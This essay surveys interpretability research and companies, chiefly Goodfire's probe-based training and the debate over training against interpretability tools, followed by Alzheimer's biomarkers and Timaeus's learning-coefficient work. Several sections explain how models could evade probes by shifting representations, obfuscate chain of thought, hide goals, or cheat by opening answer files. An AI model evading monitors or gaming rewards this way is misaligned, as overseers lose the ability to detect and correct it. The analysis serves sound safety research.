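Training against hallucinations could easily make a model overly cautious or damage its other abilities. The trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't simply learned to say less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time. Scores on ten standard tests barely changed. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, while the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 26.3 to 27.3.

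These test scores are less reassuring because the original model scored well below its published figures. It scored 23.3 instead of 83.8 on one set of maths problems, and 72.3 instead of 94.4 on an easier set. Tests that understate the model's ability this much may also miss some loss of ability. The researchers also saw answers occasionally degenerate after repeated or severe corrections.

They then checked whether the probes still worked on the trained model's activations, and 85 percent of the claims the probes flagged there were false. During training, the reward probes had read only the frozen copy's activations. When the researchers used these probes to choose among 32 responses, reading the trained model's activations worked about as well as reading the frozen copy's. A company could therefore run the system without keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

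This is good evidence that rewarding a model through a probe needn't make the probe useless, but the test was fairly easy. The comparison used a single training run, and the frozen copy meant that training didn't directly reward the model for disturbing its own representations. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so the model could have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes without anyone noticing, although the researchers checked many of the judgements by hand. They accept that more training might eventually produce a model that evades the probe.

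The frozen copy also limits what the method can be used for. It can flag a doubtful claim about a battle because it contains roughly as much historical knowledge as the trained model. But it could not detect a goal that the trained model had acquired during training if the model's text didn't reveal it.

### What Goodfire means by intentional design

*Features as Rewards* is an early example of a larger programme that Goodfire calls intentional design. McGrath describes current training as guess-and-check, because developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. They find out only afterwards what the model has learned. He wants tools that show what each training example is about to teach the model, so that developers can choose which lessons it keeps. He compares this to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

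His example is a text in which someone solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire gives each entry in an SAE's dictionary a score:

sᵢ = average over tokens of fᵢ(dᵢ · g)

As before, fᵢ is how active the entry is and dᵢ is its direction. The gradient g lists how fast the training error would change as each activation increased. A negative score means strengthening the entry would reduce the error, so training will tend to strengthen it. For the pirate text, the scores pick out maths and pirate talk. They also pick out encouraging language and sentences beginning with "So", which nobody meant to teach.

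The developer could then keep the maths and discard the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model is still being trained on pirate talk and learns to represent it another way. McGrath says that some algorithms avoid this, but he doesn't describe them in the essay. He groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop", short for backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should change. Preventative steering illustrates the principle well, because it supplies the trait from outside, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.

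McGrath admits that a developer could solve the pirate problem more simply by writing maths examples in plain English. His approach would have the advantage of working on each example during training, without extra data. A person could say "stop talking like a pirate", and the system would turn that into changes to particular parts of the network. Eventually, a language model given a written set of principles might monitor the process and decide what the model in training should generalise from each example.

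Shaping training this way depends on knowing what a model's parts do. When Anthropic suppressed features related to security risks and unsafe code in Claude Mythos Preview, the model became more aggressive, probably because it had been using those features to recognise what it shouldn't do. McGrath acknowledges that current tools handle only fairly simple behaviours, and that what those parts represent can change during training. He also sees intentional design as a way to measure progress in interpretability, by testing whether the tools make training produce the desired result. This test is more useful than a reconstruction score, but an intervention can succeed even if the researchers' explanation of it is wrong.

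### How a penalty can spoil the probe

The main objection is easiest to see when a developer adds a probe's score directly to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = task error + λp, where p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the model's activations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The score p can fall because the model stops misbehaving, or because it represents the misbehaviour in a way that the probe doesn't detect.

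Suppose a model's activations are (1, 0) when it cheats, and the probe has w = (4, 0) and b = −2. The probe's total is 2, so p is 0.88. Now suppose training changes the weights so that cheating produces (0, 1) instead, and later layers learn to read the new direction. The probe's total drops to −2 and p to 0.12, which is also what it reads for activations of (0, 0), when the model isn't cheating. The model cheats exactly as before. If cheating earns one point on the task and the penalty is twice the probe score, the totals are as follows:

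| What the model does | Task reward | Probe score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't cheat | 0 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| Cheats, and the probe detects it | 1 | 0.88 | −0.76 |
| Cheats, with the representation moved | 1 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

With the penalty, honesty scores better in training than detectable cheating, as the developer intended, but undetectable cheating scores better still. The developer sees the probe's reading fall from 0.88 to 0.12 whether or not the model has become honest. Without the penalty, the probe would at least have revealed a problem.

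Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of attempts to build powerful AI, made the general point in *AGI ruin* (2022), published on LessWrong: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, turned this into a rule. He argued that developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method the model used to produce it or on the techniques people use to read that method. He called breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique" because it destroys developers' ability to see what is going on where they most need it.

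Following the rule doesn't guarantee that a model stays readable. jacob_drori, lukemarks and colleagues (2025), in *[Paper] Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, found that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can still make the chain of thought less revealing. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise to safe-looking reasoning. Such reasoning may also make a safe answer more likely, in which case training rewards both. Training can therefore affect the instruments even when it doesn't use their readings, though training on a probe's score presumably affects the probe more.

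### Ways to protect the instrument

Whether training produces the outcome in the table's last row depends on how easy that outcome is to reach. When the penalty is part of the loss, the gradient indicates which changes to the activations would lower the score, and the easiest change may be to move the representation. McGrath accepts that straightforward versions of this approach fail in just the way critics fear.

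In reinforcement learning, the model gets no such directions. It has to happen upon a response that scores well before training can reinforce it. Nanda finds this less worrying. A commenter on his post thought it might be worse, because a trick that works without any information about a particular probe would probably fool other probes too. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that some types of probe failed under this kind of pressure and others kept working. But they explicitly rewarded models for evading detection, so their results test how robust probes are and are a poor guide to how often evasion would arise in ordinary training.

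Another commenter pointed out that developers have been doing something similar for years. A reward model is often a language model with a linear scorer on its last layer, which is more or less a probe. Training on such scores has had no obvious ill effects on interpretability. The comparison fits *Features as Rewards* well, because its frozen copy is also a separate network that grades text. It applies much less to reading and rewarding the activations of the model being trained.

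Developers can also hold some tools back from training. In the example, a new probe with w = (0, 4) would immediately detect the moved representation. McGrath suggests using tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, during training and saving slower, more powerful ones, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model, for a final test. But many interpretability tools share assumptions about how networks represent things, so a change that defeats one may defeat others. McGrath calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in training a frontier model (one of the most capable).

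Developers can also undermine the final test by retraining until a model passes it. Suppose every attempt at training produces a bad model, and the test wrongly passes 10 percent of bad models. A developer who retrains after each failure has a 65 percent chance of getting a bad model through within ten attempts. This repeated selection has much the same effect as putting the test into the loss. The same thing happens faster if the developer keeps retraining the probe during the run, because each new probe puts pressure on wherever the representation has moved. Nanda fears this would eventually produce representations that no simple probe can read.

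The post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes stricter conditions. Developers would train on interpretability only at the end, with no capabilities training afterward, and would trust the result no more than the version before it. They would run all safety evaluations on the earlier version and would have to publish it. These conditions would protect the evidence about the earlier model but give developers no new evidence that the final one was safer.

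### An analogy with the brain

Steven Byrnes, who draws on neuroscience to think about AI safety, agrees that the simple version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that the human brain does something similar without ruining itself. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering. He infers from this that the brain's reward system can respond to particular activations within a person's learned model of the world.

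He argues that this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs change mainly in response to whether predictions come true. So wishing that a friend weren't suffering doesn't directly change the belief that she is. A language model has no such separation, so a penalty can alter the representation the probe reads.

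Byrnes soon found a flaw in this. If a model already happened to have two ways of deceiving people, one that set off the alarm and one that didn't, the reward would still reinforce the second. The separation only prevents training from directly creating the undetectable version. He also notes that people find many ways to avoid uncomfortable feelings about others. A commenter suggested using gradient routing, which limits which weights a given training signal can change, to build the separation into a language model, but admitted that nobody knows whether models have distinct weights for desires.

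### The dispute over Goodfire

Goodfire published McGrath's essay on 5 February 2026, the same day it announced a large funding round. In a LessWrong shortform post, themanxloiner asked whether the funding was a big deal for the field. One critic replied that there was now a lab whose whole purpose was to "measure misalignment with interpretability and then train against that measurement", and guessed that this would make interpretability harder overall.

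McGrath answered in the same thread. He said he would endorse such techniques in a frontier training run only if someone found a strong way to keep training and testing separate. He also said Goodfire wouldn't work on self-improving superintelligence. The critic called the first statement a substantial update and agreed that measuring the size of the risks would be valuable. But the critic doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to do it, citing its commercial focus and its past use of non-disparagement agreements, which stop staff from criticising an employer. McGrath accepted this as a fair reason for distrust and said the company's default paperwork no longer included these agreements.

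They also disagreed about guess-and-check. McGrath considers it an expensive way to build models, while the critic considers it one of the main assurances that nobody has optimised a model's internals to look good. Both can be right, because developers who see more during training can fix more, but when they test the model they have fewer signs left to check that they haven't already trained on.

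Commenters in a separate thread, *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, asked whether choosing among the parts of a gradient really differs from the forbidden technique. One answered that it would only if the developer knew and correctly interpreted every part, since otherwise the training pressure would move into the parts that nobody understands. Another compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. The first objection is serious for any method based on SAEs, because their dictionaries leave out so much. It applies less to preventative steering, which removes the pressure instead of redirecting it, at least for the part of the trait that the vector captures.

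Nanda published his post on 7 February, partly in response to the criticism of Goodfire. He finds the taboo odd, since his own team, Anthropic Fellows and the non-profit FAR have all done such research. Every training method optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on activations. Some goals, such as behaving well for the right reasons instead of because someone is watching, may be much easier to specify internally. He also doubts that there is much of a monitoring tool to protect yet, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

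His critics replied that developers need a detector that training hasn't touched. If outputs look fine, a developer can check the chain of thought, and then the activations. But if the developer has also trained on the activations, good readings may only mean that training has hidden the problem. Nanda answered that activations can be read with many tools, and that training that breaks a linear probe might leave non-linear probes or activation oracles intact. He said nobody knows whether it would, or whether a fresh probe would work after training against a frozen one. *Features as Rewards* comes close to answering the second question, but it reused the old probes, and the model had little to gain by hiding its errors.

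One critic thought that companies would not wait for such answers. If a technique appeared to solve reward hacking, they would use it unless someone had already shown that it hid the problem, when they should first have to show that it didn't. Nanda expected the engineering to be difficult enough to prevent casual use, but a commenter with experience of large training systems estimated that adding a probe would take a few days at most.

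People also argued about whether Goodfire would sell these methods to the companies building the most powerful models. McGrath thought this highly unlikely on commercial grounds, since there are few such companies and they could cut Goodfire out. He wouldn't rule it out, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, or a training method that had met a high standard. He confirmed another participant's statement that training on interpretability was one of several directions and not crucial to the company's profits. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and Balsam the following month, presented intentional design as a new research pillar. A critic on Nanda's thread had feared that Goodfire would help frontier companies train on internals for money. The critic was relieved to hear that this wasn't the main plan, but wanted to see who the customers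 turned out to be.

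## Companies that sell interpretability

The customers Goodfire has named include Rakuten, which uses its probes to detect personal information; the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group; and Prima Mente, a start-up that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in blood. Their needs are more ordinary than protection from a scheming model. Prima Mente, for example, wanted to know what its model had learned about the disease. Investors have put about $200 million into Goodfire, expecting many others to pay for such services.

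### How Goodfire raised its money

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Thomas McGrath founded Goodfire in San Francisco in 2024. McGrath had led a research team at Google DeepMind. The staff recall in Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that they worked for months in a windowless room at South Park Commons, one of the company's investors. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

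Goodfire raised $7 million in a seed round in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led the April 2025 round, and Anthropic took part. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, Anthropic invested $1 million, or 2 percent of the round, and it was the company's first direct investment in another start-up. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei calls mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

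B Capital led Goodfire's February 2026 funding round. Yan-David Erlich, a partner at B Capital, used to work at Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs. SVDaily published the press release as *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), though the headline gets the amount wrong. In it, Erlich recalls thousands of teams that could monitor their models but couldn't tell why the models behaved as they did. On this view, interpretability is a tool that engineers lack, and anyone who trains a model might buy it.

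In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November. ITHome summarises the report, which relies on unnamed sources. A senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial deal. The companies didn't agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run by staying independent and selling its technology to several AI developers.

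McGrath gave a commercial reason for not expecting to sell training methods to the leading developers. That reason looks weaker now that OpenAI has reportedly considered paying billions for Goodfire, although OpenAI's interest seems to have come from its own security incidents. In November Goodfire agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI.

### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire's first main product was Ember, an interface to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. A programmer could see which SAE features were active in the model and turn them up or down. An automatic mode picked the features and their strengths from a short written request. When Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024, it proposed a defense against jailbreaks in which the program turns up the feature for refusing if features typical of a jailbreak become active. Another demonstration used only three features to classify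 the sentiment of financial text and was right 75 percent of the time. Early users included Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, a company that attacks models to find their weaknesses.

Early in 2025 AxBench showed that prompting a model steered it better than SAE features did, which removed one reason to pay for such an interface. At a conference organised by AI Engineer that year, Mark Bissell of Goodfire used Ember to find and change the feature behind a model's failure to keep something confidential. AI Engineer noted in its write-up that Goodfire hoped for guarantees like those of ordinary software, but that the demonstration showed only that it could inspect and change one failure. Goodfire retired the demo and the programming interface in February 2026.

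The same month, Goodfire announced what it calls a model design environment, a set of tools for studying a model and its training data, changing the model's behaviour and monitoring it in use. It now sells these tools as Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico as including an AI agent that plans experiments on a customer's model, runs them and learns from the results.

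Goodfire charges companies $1,000 a month per seat, according to The Cognitive Revolution, while projects in which its engineers work with the customer can easily cost more than $1 million. A $1 million project brings in about as much as 83 seats do in a year. A few large customers could therefore strongly influence what Goodfire's researchers work on.

Many of the announced partnerships are in science. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, used Goodfire's tools on Evo 2, its model of DNA. Arc co-founder Patrick Hsu credits the tools with extracting new biological concepts. Goodfire announced a partnership in materials science with Radical AI in July 2025 and one in genomic medicine in September 2025.

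### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

To train an SAE on a large model, engineers first have to collect the model's activations, which is mainly an engineering problem. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's trillion-weight model, Goodfire's engineers wanted 3 billion tokens, about half the length of the English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens a second, collecting the activations would take almost a year. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the engineers cut that to about six hours.

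The model is too big for one graphics processor, so eight share it, each holding a slice of the weights. The engineers ran it with SGLang, an open-source program that uses the processors efficiently by packing text from several documents into one batch and cutting long documents into pieces. Researchers need to know which token each activation belongs to, so Goodfire's version of the program saves a record with every batch and uses it to put the activations back in order.

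The engineers made the job easier in two ways. They had the model process existing text rather than generate new text, so it could handle many tokens at once instead of one after another. They also copied the residual stream just after the multilayer perceptron added its output, when the eight processors had already combined their partial results. Copying it earlier would have required collecting and joining eight fragments.

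To save the activations without holding up the model, each processor makes a quick copy in its own memory and goes on to the next batch. A second process moves the copy to the computer's ordinary memory, and a third sorts it, compresses it and writes it to disk.

One group of eight processors handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten groups could finish the run in about six hours. If each processor cost $3 an hour to rent, the total would be roughly $1,400. The result for a single layer takes up 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Storing all 61 of Kimi's layers would take about 2,000 terabytes.

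Doing this for one layer requires engineers who can modify a program like SGLang. It also requires the weights, which Moonshot publishes but most leading American developers don't. Computing power is evidently not what stops most researchers. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used it to steer the model's chain of thought during generation. Its examples of the features and the steering show that the system works, but not how much of the model the SAE captures.

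### The Alzheimer's biomarkers

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on such fragments and other human DNA. The training data also recorded methylation, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. The company then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

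The classifier worked well, but Prima Mente didn't know which of thousands of possible signals it relied on, and lacked the laboratory time to test them all. Goodfire's researchers worked with Prima Mente's team to narrow them down, according to *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*. They published the details in January 2026 in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

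They began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately predicted a fragment's methylation and length, but were less accurate about where in the genome it came from. Since probes couldn't show which of these the classifier used, the researchers trained an SAE on the same layer and estimated how much each of its entries affected the diagnosis. Nine entries accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked methylation, but not fragment length, to Alzheimer's.

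Next, the researchers tried to do without Pleiades. They took seven measures of fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate signals. With so many candidates and only 81 people, some would match the diagnoses by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the same people and kept the 11 signals chosen at least 90 percent of the time. Resampling removes the weakest coincidences but not those present across the whole group, so the more important test was on new people.

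For that the researchers used 25 people from another study. The table gives ranking scores, where 0.5 is again guessing:

| Signals used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Length did better than chance, but the other two signals may not have on their own. With 25 people, the uncertainty is large. If 12 of them were patients, a single spoiled sample could move the score by as much as 0.08. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap considerably, so length may not be the better signal. The formula that combined all three signals did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that it detects Alzheimer's specifically.

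Goodfire acknowledges that although interpretability showed what drove the model's predictions, fragment length could be a sign of the disease or a side effect of how the samples were collected. In its research post, the company called the work an early proof of concept. A week later, in its funding announcement, it called the work the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks). Calling the finding major seems premature, since it was tested on only 25 people.

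None of this is independent validation. The 25 people came from a separate study, but Goodfire and Prima Mente ran the test themselves. Goodfire said in January that validation in larger groups was under way, and in a later customer story it still promised a publication. The biotechnology news outlet GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89 percent success, and that Prima Mente is using it in a clinical study at 15 British sites. If the study goes well, it will be good evidence that Pleiades works, but it won't show that fragment length is the reason unless the researchers test length separately.

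Even so, this is the kind of microscope Olah described. McGrath had already worked on a paper in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster, a counterexample to Filan's doubts about learning from a model's internals. The Alzheimer's work will be a second counterexample if the biomarkers hold up. For now, it has given Prima Mente the short list to test that the company wanted.

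### Other companies

Resect AI raised $25 million in September 2026, half as much as Goodfire's round of April 2025. Unlike Goodfire, Guide Labs trains language models that are meant to be interpretable from the start, so that nobody has to work out their concepts afterwards. In 2024, Tilde used SAE features to stop a model from using a particular construct in its code, one of the few practical tasks on which SAEs have beaten simpler methods. Martian sells a router that sends each request to the language model likely to handle it best, and it presents research into how models work as a way to predict which model that will be.

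Other firms have moved partly away from explaining networks. Conjecture, a London company, published early work on SAEs by Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun in 2022, then turned to building AI systems whose steps people can follow. Leap Laboratories started with tools for explaining classifiers and later used its methods to find patterns in scientific data. Its founder, Jessica Rumbelow, co-wrote the 2025 review of open problems with Sharkey and others.

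### What customers want and what safety needs

Ho thinks commercial failures and safety failures have the same cause, that developers don't know what they are changing inside a model. His example, in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter people extravagantly and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested the update but learned of the problem from users. The update made the product worse and could have harmed people, and either would have been reason enough to pay for a tool that revealed the change before release.

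In another case, Ai2, a non-profit lab that publishes its training data along with its models, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Such training can improve a model overall while weakening a safeguard in a particular situation (Ai2, 2026). Any developer would want to know about that, whether or not it worries about AI taking over.

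In November 2026 Goodfire announced a training method that aims to reduce cheating by using probes to reward models for solving a task in the right way, an example of its intentional design. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth's article for TIME, describes a test in which models had to solve maths problems next to a file of answers that they were told not to open. With ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says its method sharply reduces cheating, but it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Such a method should be useful both to customers who want honest test results and to researchers who fear deception, provided it doesn't teach models to hide their cheating from the probe.

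The interests diverge when the customer can't see the problem. Rakuten can tell whether a probe finds addresses, and Prima Mente can compare a prediction with a diagnosis. But if a model had a hidden goal and still did excellent work, its owner would see nothing wrong. If an interpretability company searched for such a goal and found nothing, the owner couldn't tell whether the search was good or useless, and so would have little reason to pay more for a good one.

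Customers also have no reason to pay to prevent harm that falls on other people. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and its owner would bear $100 million of that. Preventing this is worth $1 million a year to the world but only $10,000 to the owner, which is less than the price of one seat on Silico. Liability law, regulation or bad publicity could raise the owner's share. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire suggest that a serious incident creates demand, though too late to prevent that incident.

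Customers with heavy traffic want tools that don't slow it down. Goodfire advertised Ember's defence against jailbreaks as having no effect on speed or cost. Demand for fast tools is good for safety when it gets a monitor into use, as happened with the probes at Google and Anthropic. It is less helpful for audits, which may take weeks of experiments and delay a release. Bissell and Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, are trying to turn looking inside a model into a repeatable workflow, according to Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026). This suits recurring problems, but a hidden goal might appear only once, in a form nobody has seen before.

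Scientific discovery has the weakest connection to safety. There is no reason to expect a model of DNA such as Pleiades to deceive anyone, so success with it doesn't show that the same tools would find deception in a language model. Goodfire replies that working on real models gives its researchers feedback they wouldn't otherwise get. This is a fair point, because interpretability methods have often looked good until someone tried to use them. Income from science could also pay for research that no customer would order, such as the audit of neurons in October 2026, if the managers choose to fund it.

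Goodfire also offers customers more capable models, the result Segerie feared from interpretability. The company doesn't treat this as a drawback. Ho argues in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that people will need to understand, edit and debug neural networks to use them safely and reliably for critical work. That is a reason to want the tools, but a developer could use them to build a stronger model sooner without making it any safer.

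The tools can be misused, because a customer who can turn up a model's feature for refusing can presumably also turn it down. In a December 2024 statement on safety, McGrath said Goodfire had removed features linked to dangerous content and malicious behaviour from Ember, and was filtering users' inputs and the models' outputs. Safety researchers could apply to study the removed features. These were sensible precautions for a public interface, but they applied to Ember, which Goodfire has since retired. The statement doesn't cover which customers Goodfire would turn away, or what it would do if its work made a dangerous model more capable.

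Its status as a public benefit corporation doesn't settle this either. The status protects managers who give up revenue for safety, but nobody outside the company can make them do it. In Delaware, where most American start-ups register, only shareholders can sue to enforce a company's public purpose.

That December, as it prepared to release its SAEs for the two Llama models, Goodfire promised more specifically to develop safety evaluations as its work grew and to base a Responsible Scaling Plan on them. It judged that the release itself wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of biological attacks or mass persuasion, because the underlying models weren't capable enough. Goodfire's list of company posts up to the end of February 2026 doesn't include a Responsible Scaling Plan.

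## The research programmes of small non-profit labs

Unlike Goodfire, which needs customers, a non-profit lab needs donors, who may be willing to wait years for an idea to produce results. Four of these labs have taken approaches that most interpretability researchers don't use. Timaeus studies how structure forms during training, and Simplex predicts the shape that a model's internal beliefs should take. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate a model's behaviour without running it, while Transluce builds AI systems that investigate other AI systems.

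### How much slack the weights have

Timaeus launched in October 2023 to apply singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to neural networks. The theory treats the loss, the error that training reduces, as a landscape with one dimension per weight. A trained model sits near the bottom of a valley whose floor is flat in many directions, because some weights can change, alone or together, without affecting the model's predictions.

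The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this flatness. Take all the settings of the weights near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε above the minimum, and call their volume V(ε). As the tolerance ε approaches zero, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (In some valleys there is also a logarithmic factor, which matters much less.) Four losses with only two weights, u and v, show how this works:

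| Loss | Settings within ε of the minimum | λ | Volume left when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | A disc | 1 | 50% |
| (u + v)² | A strip | 1/2 | 71% |
| u⁴ | A wider strip | 1/4 | 84% |
| 0 | Everything nearby | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the data determine only their sum. The parameters of a model with a low LLC can vary a lot with little effect on the loss, and in that sense its solution is simpler.

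Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Researchers instead let the weights wander at random near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β sets how strongly the loss limits the weights' movement. In a flat valley the weights can move far without the loss rising much, so the estimate is low.

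### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention. They marked a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which divided the training into five stages. Then they used conventional tests to find out what the model had learned in each:

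| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use word order and learned common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Other heads learned to copy from earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

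The third and fourth stages build an induction circuit. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text and "the" appears again, the circuit finds the earlier "the" and predicts "cat".

The researchers could see from the curve that something was happening without knowing about induction circuits. A developer could likewise track the LLC while training a much larger model and investigate whenever the curve changed direction. But the curve doesn't show what has changed, and Hoogland and colleagues expect only fairly large changes to appear in it, so a new hidden goal might not show up. They also can't fully explain why the LLC fell during the third stage, as if the model were becoming simpler while it acquired new parts.

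A refined version of the local learning coefficient (LLC) lets only one component's weights vary. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Filan (2024) interviewed Hoogland about using it to find a previously unknown circuit in a language model.

### Choosing which rule a model learns

The more ambitious use of the theory is to control what a model learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from the fact that two solutions can fit the training data equally well and still behave differently on new inputs. For an ideal statistical learner, the theory predicts which one wins. The learner favours the solution with the lower LLC, because more settings of the weights produce it, and after n examples the odds in its favour are roughly

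n^(difference in λ)

With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5 between the two solutions' LLCs, the odds are about 100 to 1. A developer who wanted the less likely solution could therefore look for training examples that change the LLCs.

Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. They left out of the training data strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that just counts accepts them.

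The researchers took models that had learned each rule and measured how much each training example would raise or lower the LLC if it carried more weight. They used the results to design two kinds of extra example, then trained 100 new models on each dataset. Both rules gave the same answer on every example in all three datasets:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
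| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra strings that are hard for the nesting rule | 0.004 |
| With extra strings meant to be hard for the counting rule | 0.497 |

The first addition eliminated nesting. The second made it more common, as Wang and Murfet intended, but they had meant to do this by raising the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC fell for both solutions, and it fell more for nesting. They suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for their approximation, which assumes tiny changes.

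This is a small-scale version of the problem of two models that pass the same tests. If one solution is to be honest and another is to be honest only when watched, a developer would want to choose data that favours the first. But to use this method, the developer would already need an example of each kind of model and would need to know which was which. The theory also describes an ideal learner, and Wang and Murfet acknowledge that they are only hypothesising that ordinary training favours the same solutions.

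### A test on a billion weights

In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of weights. This shows that researchers can compute the techniques' numbers for such models, but not whether the numbers match what the models' parts do. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a November paper from the University of California, Los Angeles, reports mixed results on whether they match.

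The researchers used Pythia-1B, which has 144 components, counting both attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. Using interventions alone, they first identified 26 of these components as a circuit for matching brackets. They then estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of all 144, and compared the ranking by LLC with a ranking by how much the output changed when they switched each component off. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. On brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified a circuit, it was 0.16.

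Ji and colleagues also criticise the standard way of estimating the LLC. At this scale, the weights wandered by several times their typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the original model. When the researchers held the weights close enough to prevent this, the estimate depended only on the settings they chose. When Ji and colleagues used a more careful method, nearly everything they measured was ordinary curvature, which older theories already describe, and the next correction added about 0.03 percent.

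Timaeus has some reason to think that curvature isn't enough. In a second small model, which learned to fit lines to data, Hoogland and colleagues found that standard measures of curvature didn't show the clear stages that the LLC did. But another of the new results is discouraging for anyone hoping to watch dangerous mechanisms form. Across the 154 saved versions of Pythia-1B, changes in a component's curvature tracked changes in its importance with a correlation of 0.51. Replacing the component's own importance with the median for the whole model gave 0.50. Most of the signal was therefore a trend that all the components shared, which can't show where a mechanism is forming. Other measures were more specific, but the one closest to the LLC hardly reflected the growing importance of parts of the bracket circuit. Ji and colleagues tested only one model on one artificial task, so Timaeus's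 methods may do better elsewhere.

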